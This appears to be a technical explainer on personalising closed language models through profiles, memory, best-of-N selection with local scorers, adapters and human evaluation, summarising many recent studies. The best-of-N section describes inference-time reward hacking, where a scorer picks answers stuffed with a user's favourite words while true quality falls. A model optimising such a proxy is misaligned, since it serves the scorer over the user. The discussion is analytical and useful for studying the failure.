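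Claude has three settings that the user controls directly, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*: instructions for the whole account, instructions for one project, and styles. The preset styles include Formal, Concise and Explanatory, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude just got a major personalization upgrade*. Project instructions are useful for a preference that applies only to certain work, because they don't affect anything outside the project. Claude has also had memory for all users since March 2026. After each chat, it extracts details such as the person's role and preferred format and keeps them in a running summary, as Glennon explains in *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*.

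### Preferences lost in long conversations

A preference in the prompt can still have no effect. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, built a test called RealPref to measure this. They created 100 fictional users with ten preferences each and placed the preferences in long conversation histories. Some users stated a preference outright, while others mentioned it in passing, implied it through their tone, or revealed it gradually by describing experiences in several conversations. At the end, the user asked an open question to which the preference was relevant.

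The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell at every step as the history grew from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. They also fell when more unrelated conversation came after the preference, even though the total length stayed the same. This is a good reason to repeat important preferences next to the request. GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer models may handle longer histories.

One sentence asking the model to recall the user's preferences added about 35 tokens to the prompt. With a prompt of 147,000 tokens, that sentence helped the GPT-5 models about as much as retrieving the five most similar past exchanges. With 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked best.

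Retrieval worked less well when users had only implied their preferences. In a small test on Qwen3 235B, Guo and colleagues compared retrieval with Mem0, a memory system that turns the conversation into stored memories. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they showed awareness of the preference.

| How the user expressed the preference | Retrieved exchanges | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
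| Direct statement | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Tone or style | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Experiences over several conversations | 3.70 | 4.29 |

A preference may become clear only from several past exchanges, which probably explains Mem0's advantage in the last row. A written profile has the same advantage if whoever writes it has noticed the pattern.

The models were also worse at extending a preference to a new area. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, environmentally friendly cosmetics may well want similar cleaning products. It is safer to record both the preference and the reason for it in a profile.

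### Preferences applied where they do not belong

The opposite failure is to follow a preference when the situation calls for something else. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations that share a user preference and a request. The preference should guide the answer in only one situation of each pair. In the other, the recommendation might be for somebody else, or the user might be short of money.

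One user, who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee, asked what to order at a market. When the user's wristband had enough credit for a pour-over, Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended one. When it had only enough for the self-service urn, Claude told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

Lu and colleagues tested eight models by having them first choose among four prepared replies for each situation, then write their own. The table shows results for four of the models.

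| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote suitable answers in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

The models could often recognise a suitable reply but rarely wrote one for both situations. A language model judged the written answers, and the results leave out pairs in which an answer offered alternatives without choosing between them. The situations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower. Even so, the gap between recognising and writing a suitable reply is too large to ignore, and a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed most of it.

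Neither reducing the list of memories from 16 to five nor moving it to another part of the prompt consistently helped the models choose among replies. A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, worked better. It raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when choosing among replies, seven of the eight models also became less likely to use a preference that did apply.

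Checking whether a preference is relevant to the topic does not solve the problem. A classifier given only the preference and the request accepted the preference in both situations for 99.4% of the pairs, because a preference about coffee, for example, is relevant to any question about coffee. Step 3 therefore also has to account for the situation, including who the answer is for and what the person can afford.

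The results also suggest using a separate call to the model to decide which preferences apply, then including only those in the prompt for the answer. The model can't misapply a preference that isn't in its prompt. Mistakes in the first call would still carry over, and there would be many on these difficult cases.

### Wishes that are hard to put into words

Some preferences are left out of a profile because the person can't describe them. Few people could explain what makes their emails sound like them. Yazan and colleagues tried to capture such preferences by calculating features of an author's past texts and describing them in the prompt, for instance by listing the author's ten most frequent words or sentence patterns. They also added texts by very different authors for contrast.

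With Gemma 2 27B, the best combinations raised ROUGE-1 over retrieved examples alone, from 0.437 to 0.501 on tweets, 0.214 to 0.228 on headlines and 0.475 to 0.483 on paper titles. Some of this gain may come from giving the model an author's favourite words, which could raise ROUGE without making the text sound more like the author.

Numbers were less useful than words. When the prompt gave an author's average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1, the model tended to exaggerate it, writing text that was much too positive or too negative. Anyone would find it hard to say how a sentence with a sentiment of 0.29 differs from one with 0.4, and a few examples of the person's writing are a better guide.

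## Choosing among a closed model's answers with a local scorer

People can often recognise an email that sounds like them even if they can't describe what makes it sound that way. A local scorer learns from these judgements to choose among a closed model's answers. The closed model writes several answers to the same request, and the scorer, a small model that the user controls, picks one. This requires only text access to the closed model, and the preference pairs used to train the scorer can stay on the user's own machine.

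### Best-of-N step by step

The usual procedure is best-of-N:

1. Send the request to the closed model N times, with a profile or past items in the prompt if they help.
2. Discard any answer that fails a test everybody would accept, such as one that states the wrong refund policy.
3. Have the scorer rate each remaining answer for this person.
4. Show the person the answer with the highest rating.

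In an earlier example, the scorer fitted to six choices gave a two-sentence answer about encryption a score of 1.76, a one-paragraph answer 1.46 and a one-page answer 0.87. If those were the three samples, the person would see the two-sentence answer. Step 2 is included because a scorer trained on taste may score a charming wrong answer higher than a dull correct one.

Selection can only find answers that the model actually writes. If a share p of its answers would suit the person, the chance that N samples include at least one is

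P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Samples | Chance of a suitable answer if 5% suit | If 0.1% suit | Largest shift, in nats | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.4% | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 56% | 1.6% | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 96% | 6.2% | 3.17 | 98% |

The last two columns are limits that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved. The first limit concerns the KL divergence from the model's usual output:

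KL(best-of-N ‖ generic model) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16, selection shifts the model's distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats (natural-log units). The selected answers therefore become, on geometric average, at most about six times as probable as before. No single answer can become more than 16 times as probable, because it has to appear among the 16 samples. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so it can make a rare kind of answer the usual one.

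Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which researchers had often treated as the exact divergence, can be far too high. In their example, a model with only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples one takes. Similarly, when a closed model keeps writing nearly the same answer, extra samples add cost but little choice. Where the provider fixes the temperature, a customer can get more variety by changing the prompts, for example by including different past items in each.

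The win rate is the chance that the scorer rates the selected answer above a fresh answer from the same model. It can be high even when the selected answer rarely suits the person. If only 0.1% of the model's answers suit the person, the best of 16 could win 94% of these comparisons and still be unsuitable 98% of the time. A better prompt would help more. If adding a profile of the person raised the share of suitable answers from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of finding one in 16 samples would rise from 1.6% to 56%.

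### When the scorer makes mistakes

These figures assume a perfect scorer. Suppose instead that 5% of answers suit the person, and that the scorer approves 90% of the suitable answers and rejects 90% of the unsuitable ones. Because unsuitable answers are so much more common, only 32% of the answers it approves suit the person. With 16 samples, the final answer suits the person 29% of the time, about half the rate with a perfect scorer. More samples could not raise this above 32%.

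Sampling more answers can make the result worse. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are stuffed with the person's favourite words, and the scorer rates these highest. Such an answer appears in 4% of pools of four, 15% of pools of 16 and 63% of pools of 100, and is chosen whenever it appears. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this failure by a threshold beyond which the scorer's ratings keep rising while true quality falls.

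Theorists disagree about how serious a problem this is. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and proposes a more cautious method whose performance doesn't fall as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if the aim is a high win rate, though they accept that it can still lead to reward hacking and propose a variant that doesn't. Both results make the choice of N important. A sensible way to choose it is to have the person compare the answers selected from pools of, say, 4 and 16, and to stop increasing N when they no longer prefer the answer from the larger pool.

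In practice, the scorer may be a bigger obstacle than the pool. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) sampled answers from Qwen2.5 7B on nine datasets where the user had written the reference text. Results kept improving as the pool grew when they selected the answer that overlapped most with that text, but the gains levelled off almost immediately when they used general reward models to select. The first result is an upper limit that no real scorer could reach, because the selection uses the reference text itself and benefits from chance matches in wording. It still shows that the pools contained better answers than those the reward models selected.

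Their own scorer is small and fast because it reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers, so it can't work with a closed model. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the same pools, and it did even better. It reads only text, so a customer could do the same with a closed model.

### The cost of N calls

Sixteen answers cost roughly 16 times as much as one. If the service returns only one answer per request, the customer has to send the prompt 16 times. If the prompt contains 3,000 tokens of history and each answer is 300 tokens long, the closed model processes 48,000 prompt tokens and writes 4,800 tokens, of which the person sees 300. A model that reasons before it answers also repeats the reasoning for each answer.

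The requests can run at the same time, so the person waits only for the slowest one and then the scorer. A scorer with about 100 million parameters adds little delay. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Ma and colleagues found that scoring a pool cost about as much as generating it. Best-of-16 may be worthwhile for an important email, but a support desk that handles 500 requests a day would need 8,000 calls to the model a day.

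### BBox-Adapter

*BBox-Adapter* trains a scorer of 100 to 300 million parameters to steer a closed model. The paper calls it an adapter, although it adds no weights to the closed model. The goal is to sample from

P′(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × exp(g(x, y))

where P is the closed model and g is the scorer's rating. This has the same form as the best model in preference training, with g in place of the reward divided by β. The customer can't calculate P, but doesn't need to, because sampling from the closed model already produces answers in proportion to it.

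Training uses sets of answers to the same question, one good and the rest less good. The loss is

loss = −log [exp(g(good answer)) / Σ exp(g(each answer))]

plus a penalty on large ratings that keeps training stable. With only two answers in the set, the main term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The good answer can come from a dataset, a person or a stronger model acting as judge. Training then repeats the following steps:

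1. Sample new answers from the closed model, using the current scorer to select among them.
2. If one of them is better than the current good answer, make it the good answer. Treat the rest as bad ones.
3. Update the scorer on the new set.

Repeating the sampling gives the scorer harder comparisons as it improves. Otherwise, the scorer might learn only the obvious differences between the dataset's answers and the model's.

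The trained scorer can choose among complete answers or work sentence by sentence. In the second case, the closed model proposes several next sentences for each partial answer, and the scorer keeps the best partial answers, three by default. This can keep an answer from going wrong halfway through, but it requires the closed model to continue from partial text. If the service doesn't allow this, a customer would have to put the partial text in the prompt and ask the model to continue it.

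The researchers compared both versions with Azure's fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5. The costs are for answering 1,000 questions at the prices of the time.

| Method | Yes/no reasoning, accuracy | Cost | School arithmetic, accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 66.6% | $0.41 | 67.5% | $1.22 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 76.9% | $7.50 | 69.9% | $28.30 |
| Scorer, complete answers | 69.9% | $2.20 | 71.1% | $3.10 |
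| Scorer, sentence by sentence | 71.6% | $5.37 | 74.3% | $12.46 |

Fine-tuning did better on the reasoning questions and worse on arithmetic. Fine-tuning for the two tasks cost $153 and $216.50, while training each scorer cost less than $12. The saving on the price of answers would not apply to a service that charges the same for a tuned model as for the original.

Access to the weights made a clear difference in another test. On the reasoning questions, the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B scored 59.9% alone, 66.1% with a scorer and 73.8% with a LoRA adapter of similar size, so the scorer achieved less than half of the adapter's gain.

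A scorer trained for one model can also work with another. The scorers trained with GPT-3.5 raised Mixtral's accuracy by 4.1 points on the reasoning questions and 9.3 on a test of truthfulness, but by only 0.15 on arithmetic. Reusing a scorer could be valuable when a provider retires a model, though the owner should test it again on the replacement.

All these tasks have right answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about personal taste. Still, an untrained scorer made GPT-3.5 perform worse than it did alone, so a new user's scorer should start from other people's preferences or stay off until it has learned enough to help.

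### HYDRA: one head per user

HYDRA, a method by Zhuang and colleagues, personalises both the prompt and the choice of answer. A reranker sorts retrieved past items by how useful they are likely to be, and the top four go into the closed model's prompt. The model then writes eight answers, and an answer scorer picks one.

Both parts learn from the person's history, which records past requests and what the person did:

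- For the reranker, software adds one past item at a time to the prompt for an earlier request. An item counts as useful if the closed model's output then matches what the person did, or comes close enough in wording.
- For the answer scorer, the closed model writes eight answers to each earlier request. Those that match what the person did count as good.

Each part has a shared base model with 110 million parameters and a small network, called a head, for each user. The base is trained on data from all users, and each head only on data from its own user. Adding a new user means training a new pair of heads while the base stays fixed.

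Adding a new user still requires fitting the answer scorer to training data from the closed model. Fitting it to 50 new users took between 28 minutes and 2 hours 23 minutes, depending on the task. For one person with an average history of 287 news articles, the closed model would have to generate about 2,300 answers, at eight per article.

Zhuang and colleagues compared HYDRA with prompting on five LaMP tasks, using GPT-3.5 as the closed model. They first trained on 100 users and tested on 50, then repeated the comparison with 1,000 training users and 500 test users. The table shows the best prompting method for each task.

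| Task and metric | Prompting, 50 users | HYDRA, 50 users | Prompting, 500 users | HYDRA, 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News category, accuracy | 68.0% | 78.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |
| Film tag, accuracy | 52.0% | 54.0% | 41.8% | 44.6% |
| Star rating, average error | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.328 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.173 | 0.178 | 0.167 | 0.175 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 0.419 | 0.434 | 0.480 | 0.508 |

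The average relative improvement in the smaller test was 9.01%. Most of it came from news categories and star ratings, and the gain on film tags was one extra correct answer. The larger test, which is better evidence, had an average improvement of about 9.5% by the same calculation, again with the smallest gains on writing and film tags.

The personal heads seem to matter. When Zhuang and colleagues removed personalised training from both parts in the smaller test, accuracy on film tags fell from 54% to 42% and the average error on star ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.52, but accuracy on news categories did not change.

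The HYDRA paper also tested a personalised version of BBox-Adapter. HYDRA's answer scorer did better than BBox-Adapter on star ratings and paper titles, but worse on headlines. On star ratings, BBox-Adapter's average error was 0.54, higher than the 0.48 GPT-3.5 got without any personal information.

HYDRA's reranker sometimes gave every item a score near 1, which made the ranking almost arbitrary. In other cases it ranked the less relevant items higher. The first problem is easy to catch by checking the spread of scores.

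### Mixture-of-Facets: shared heads for everybody

With HYDRA, storage grows with the number of users, by about 2.26 MB each in one implementation, and nobody can use the system until it has trained their heads. Park (2026), in *MoF*, replaces the personal heads with seven that everyone shares. The method, Mixture-of-Facets, calculates an answer's score for user u as

score = w_u1 × h₁(x, y) + w_u2 × h₂(x, y) + w_u3 × h₃(x, y)

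where h₁ to h₃ are the ratings from the three heads that best fit this user, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the three ratings are 2, 0.5 and −1. A user with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives the answer 1.25, while one with the weights reversed gives it −0.25.

Mixture-of-Facets uses a design similar to reward factorisation for both its reranker and its answer scorer. The difference is that a network called the router computes the weights from up to 128 of the user's most recent items. The router does not take the current request as input, so the weights should reflect lasting preferences. Adding a new user requires a history but no training.

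Park tested it on four LaMP tasks with GPT-3.5, eight candidate answers, and three runs of 50 test users each.

| Method | Film tag, accuracy | Star rating, average error | Headline, ROUGE-1 | Paper title, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 42.0% | 0.500 | 0.147 | 0.446 |
| Four retrieved items | 54.7% | 0.440 | 0.176 | 0.457 |
| HYDRA | 59.3% | 0.393 | 0.183 | 0.459 |
| Mixture-of-Facets, reranker only | 60.0% | 0.407 | 0.177 | 0.456 |
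| Mixture-of-Facets, scorer only | 46.7% | 0.327 | 0.161 | 0.477 |
| Mixture-of-Facets, both | 62.7% | 0.300 | 0.199 | 0.481 |

The reranker accounts for most of the gain on film tags, and the answer scorer for most of it on star ratings and paper titles. On headlines, the two together did much better than either alone. In HYDRA, too, the reranker contributed most on film tags and the scorer most on star ratings. The ratings result may be weak evidence about longer answers, though. With only five possible ratings, the scorer can learn to predict the right one itself, whereas choosing between two emails requires a judgement about style.

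With 150 test cases, the lead over HYDRA on film tags is about five correct answers. The lead also depends on taking training examples from different clusters of each person's history, which Park did to cover more of their tastes. Without this step, Mixture-of-Facets scored 58.7% on film tags, slightly below HYDRA.

The results in the table also reflect some extra training on the test users' histories. Without it, accuracy on film tags was 62.0% and headlines were no worse, but the average error on star ratings rose from 0.300 to 0.333. A larger test on 1,000 new users, with no training on their histories, gives stronger evidence. Mixture-of-Facets reached 57.7% on film tags, against 50.8% for four retrieved items, and cut the average error on star ratings from 0.449 to 0.354. Park did not include HYDRA or written profiles in that test.

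The advantage over prompting was smaller with GPT-4o mini, a newer model than GPT-3.5. This table compares Mixture-of-Facets with the best of nine prompting set-ups for each task, which slightly favours prompting.

| Task and metric | Best prompting, GPT-3.5 | Mixture-of-Facets, GPT-3.5 | Best prompting, GPT-4o mini | Mixture-of-Facets, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tag, accuracy | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
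| Star rating, average error | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.327 |
| Headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.181 | 0.199 | 0.171 | 0.180 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 0.459 | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.472 |

With GPT-4o mini, prompting did best on film tags and star ratings. On star ratings, Mixture-of-Facets did slightly worse than the model with no personal information, which had an average error of 0.320. The answer scorer alone made almost no difference to headlines or paper titles, possibly because GPT-4o mini's eight answers were too similar to offer much choice, though Park did not test this. Park concludes that the method's advantage largely carries over to the second model. This is true of its average rank across all the metrics, but not of its results on film tags and star ratings.

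Anyone who plans to use a scorer with a current model should first sample eight answers to each of a few dozen requests and ask the person to pick a favourite from each set. If the person sees little difference between the answers, a scorer can't help much.

### Rewriting answers and writing prompts

A local model can also rewrite the closed model's answer. This needs only one call to the closed model, and the result can differ from anything that model was likely to write. In *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the closed model first answers without any personal information. Software then uses the request and this answer to retrieve relevant past items, and a local model rewrites the answer to suit the person.

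Hao and colleagues trained the local model in two stages. First, GPT-4.1 mini compared generic answers with examples from users' histories and wrote out the reasoning that led from the generic answer to the personal one. The local model learned from this material how to rewrite answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded rewrites that were close to what the user had written, while the number of past items in the prompt rose from two to six.

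They report better results on LaMP than prompting, retrieval or adapters. But the local model now writes the final text, so it can introduce errors that the closed model did not make, whereas a scorer only chooses among the closed model's answers. Checking that the rewrite keeps names, numbers and warnings would catch some of these errors.

A local model can instead write the prompt. It reads the user's history and produces instructions for the current request, and the closed model writes the answer. To train the local model, software can try several sets of instructions on past requests and reward those that lead to answers the user would prefer. This method also needs only text from the closed model, but every trial requires a call to it.

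### CBP-Tuning and the provider's cooperation

Some methods described as black-box need more than an ordinary text service. In *CBP-Tuning* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the provider trains a prompt generator for a general area such as medicine. The generator produces a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed in front of the request. The customer adapts the generator to one task by adjusting 500 numbers.

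The customer needs no gradients. A search program tries a batch of lists, measures each one's loss on a small set of examples (16 in most of the tests), and then tries new lists close to the best ones. But the provider has to share the generator, accept vectors as input, and let the customer measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answers, none of which is possible with text-only access.

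In tests on medical questions and the sentiment of financial news, the customer's step raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points across three open-weight models. These tests show adaptation to a task, not to a person's taste. The provider's training was essential. An earlier method that searched for a soft prompt without a trained generator lowered Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on common-sense questions by about 6 points.

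## Testing a personalised model and comparing the routes

A profile, an adapter and a local scorer change an answer in different ways, but one procedure can test all of them because it looks only at the results. It works even with text-only access:

1. Before personalising anything, set aside some of the person's choices. The latest ones are best, because in use the method will always face choices that come after its training data. Keep near-duplicates, such as two drafts of one email, on the same side of the split.
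2. If the method includes a scorer, count how many of the held-out choices it predicts correctly.
3. Send new requests to the generic model and the personalised one, and ask the person which answer they prefer. Hide which is which and shuffle the order.
4. Run the personalised version again with someone else's profile, history or adapter.
5. Give both versions the same general tasks, to check that the model's other skills survive.

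The generic version in step 3 should differ from the personalised one only in lacking the person's data. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), Llama 2 7B chose the right film tag 3.2% of the time before any training. Training on other people's tags raised this to 47.0%, and adding a personal adapter raised it to 61.9%. Measured against the untrained model, personalisation would appear to add 59 percentage points, when it added 15. Augenstein and colleagues added a stricter baseline, a shared adapter trained to use examples of the person's writing in the prompt. A separate adapter for each person is justified only if it beats that baseline.

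Step 4 tests whether the method has learned about this person or about people in general. If a borrowed profile works as well as the person's own, the improvement isn't personal. Sui and colleagues borrowed histories from random users and from users matched on the labels they had given. Matched users are a better control, because a random user's history can do worse simply because it covers different subjects.

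For step 5, suppose both versions answer the same 500 questions. Only the generic model is right on 30 of them, and only the personalised model is right on 15, so the personalised model's accuracy is 3 percentage points lower. If personalisation made no difference to accuracy, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur about 4% of the time, so the loss is probably real.

### How many comparisons to collect

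A version that wins six comparisons out of ten may be no better than its rival, since a fair coin gives six or more heads 38% of the time. The number of comparisons needed depends on p, the true win rate:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a win rate of 60%, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194.

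| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Detecting an advantage half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. With only 20 comparisons, the personalised version has to win at least 15 to pass, and a version with a true win rate of 60% would pass about 13% of the time. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that personalisation doesn't help.

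The tester should fix the number of comparisons in advance, not counting ties. Checking after every comparison and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. This assumption fails when a few people supply many comparisons each, because a person who likes one personalised answer will probably like the next. If each person makes m comparisons and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of comparisons divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With ten people, 20 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1, the 200 comparisons provide as much information about the wider population as 69 independent ones.

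### Measures that can mislead

Few people want to make 194 comparisons, so researchers use substitutes. The simplest is word overlap. Suppose a journalist wrote "Council votes to close two libraries". The headline "Council votes not to close two libraries" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92, although it is false. "Two branch libraries will shut after council vote" gets 0.43, although the journalist might have been happy with it. A good imitation of someone's style can also have low overlap. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), passages from tuned models had ROUGE-L scores of only 0.16 to 0.23 against the authors' originals. Readers still usually found them closer to the author's style than passages by trained writers.

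Model judges can assess an answer's meaning, but they have trouble recognising good personalisation. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether they could spot answers that made too little use of the information the model had about the user. On a shared set of 100 scenarios, human annotators recognised 94.4% of these errors and the best model judge 63.9%. Model judges called 26.6% of such answers over-personalised instead. The choice of judge also matters. Across the benchmark, Kimi K2.5 recognised 66.5% of errors but wrongly flagged 24.6% of sound answers, while Qwen3 32B recognised 32.0% of errors and wrongly flagged 2.5% of sound answers.

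In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three people to compare generic answers with personalised ones from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The raters found 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones, even though the models had received only facts and preferences that people considered relevant. Every model used as a judge rated the personalised answers higher than the people did.

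Some of the open-weight judges favoured answers that mentioned a fact about the user, such as by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". The human raters had almost no preference either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the opposite direction, marking such answers down. A developer who tunes a system to score well with one of these judges may therefore only teach it to mention such facts more or less often.

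The best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings, but the three human raters had an average correlation of only about 0.33 with each other. None of the raters was the user whose preferences the answers were meant to suit, and that user might have liked some answers the raters found pointless. This also makes the 54.6% figure less certain.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked users about MyScholarQA, a personalised system that writes literature reports for researchers. It infers a profile from papers the researcher selects, then suggests ways to tailor the report. In tests with simulated researchers, a judge model preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones more than 91% of the time, but five real researchers in an early trial liked both kinds about equally.

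In later interviews, 21 researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports, but they identified nine kinds of flaw that the automatic measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated the person's expertise. When Balepur and colleagues had model judges predict the researchers' satisfaction, the judges never did better than always guessing the more common answer. Only two of 31 papers on personalisation at the ACL conference in 2025 tested their systems on real end users.

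Simulated users also make the task too easy. Zhang and colleagues had a model extract lasting facts and preferences from conversations, and annotators judged an additional 22% of the results problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. The most common fault among doubtful results was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". Models also selected 40–60% of a person's attributes as relevant to a given request, while each human annotator selected about 20%.

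These findings suggest checking the stages separately when a personalised answer loses a comparison. The profile may be wrong, the model may have used a part of it that didn't apply, or it may have used the right part badly. The person can tell whether the profile is wrong by reading it. A trained checker can also help. In a small test on 250 extracted attributes, sending the doubtful ones back for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

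A judge model is still useful for throwing out obvious failures. The tester should check its verdicts against a few dozen of the person's own before relying on it for finer distinctions.

### What retrieval and adapters each add

The same difficulties affect the research on how much a customer loses without a model's weights, since most of it uses word overlap or predicted labels. The most direct comparison is Salemi and Zamani's *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tested two methods on all seven LaMP tasks using FlanT5-XXL, an open-weight model with 11 billion weights. One method put four items from the person's history in the prompt, which text-only access allows. The other trained a separate LoRA adapter on each person's history alone, to protect privacy. The study required 37,560 adapters and more than 10,000 hours of graphics-card time.

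Retrieval improved on the generic model by an average of 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Task and metric | Generic | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper an author cited, accuracy | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Film tag, accuracy | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% | 43.1% |
| Star rating, average error | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
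| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| Email subject, ROUGE-1 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

On these figures, a customer without the weights would lose about one percentage point of average improvement. The choice of retriever matters more. Most of the best retrieval results came from a system that chose a retriever to suit each request, while plain keyword search reached only 38.7% on film tags and slightly lowered the score on tweets.

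Adapters were more likely to help people with longer histories in five of the seven tasks, while retrieval became less likely to help as histories grew. Salemi and Zamani conclude that a lack of data limits adapters and that retrieval suits new users better. However, they counted only whether each person's result improved or got worse, so the analysis doesn't show how large the gains become. They also suggest that adapters helped most with email subjects because the emails are private and FlanT5 had never seen them. But the relative gain there was 2.4%, hardly more than the 2.3% on star ratings.

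Tan and colleagues got much larger gains from adapters with OPPU, their method of training a separate adapter for each person. Accuracy on film tags rose by 12 points, compared with 0.1 in the table above. This table adds the prompting methods from their study, which put retrieved items, a written profile or both in the prompt.

| Task and metric | Best prompt, no adapter | Adapter, no personal prompt | Best combination |
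|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper an author cited, accuracy | 75.6% | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| News category, accuracy | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Film tag, accuracy | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| Star rating, average error | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 0.577 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

An adapter alone beat the best prompt on only two of the seven tasks. Adding an adapter to a personal prompt helped on all seven, though by very little on headlines. In both studies, then, the combination usually worked at least as well as prompting, but the adapter added more in one than in the other.

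The choice of test users explains part of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues picked the 100 people with the longest histories, who had written an average of 960 product reviews, while the average in Salemi and Zamani's data was 185. But this can't explain the film tags, where Tan and colleagues' users had shorter histories (56 items against 87). The results there more likely differ because Tan and colleagues had first trained Llama 2 7B on the task with other people's data, so a personal adapter only had to learn how one person differed from the rest. Salemi and Zamani's adapters each had to learn the task from a single history. It's also possible that their training had little effect on the model, since the scores barely moved in either direction.

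Tan and colleagues also trained the model to use retrieved items and profiles before they tested prompting. A customer with text-only access can't do that, so the scores in the first column of their table may overstate what prompting alone would have achieved with Llama 2.

Adapters have a clearer advantage over retrieval when nothing in the user's history resembles the request. When Tan and colleagues limited each author's history to the least relevant papers, retrieval did no better on titles than the generic model, while the adapter kept part of its gain.

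Sui and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with the same model and a similar set-up. OPPU beat retrieval on all six tasks except news categories. Their own method, LINEUP, beat both on all six. It trains 32 adapter-like factors on many people's data, selects four of them based on a person's history and current request, and fits only eight numbers to that person. Most of the personalisation comes from this selection. When they drew the candidate factors at random, accuracy on film tags fell from 63.4% to 49.7%, close to the result with no personalisation. This suggests that much of what a personal adapter learns isn't unique to one person. However, LINEUP still needs access to the model's weights.

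### Evidence from stronger models

FlanT5 and Llama 2 are far weaker than current models, which follow instructions better and may benefit more from a prompt. For example, Mixture-of-Facets no longer outperformed prompting on some tasks when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 as the closed model.

The best evidence that training still helps a stronger model comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a description of an author's style and 20 sample passages, and asked for a new passage of up to 450 words. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers compared each result with a passage by a writer from a leading creative-writing programme, without knowing which was which.

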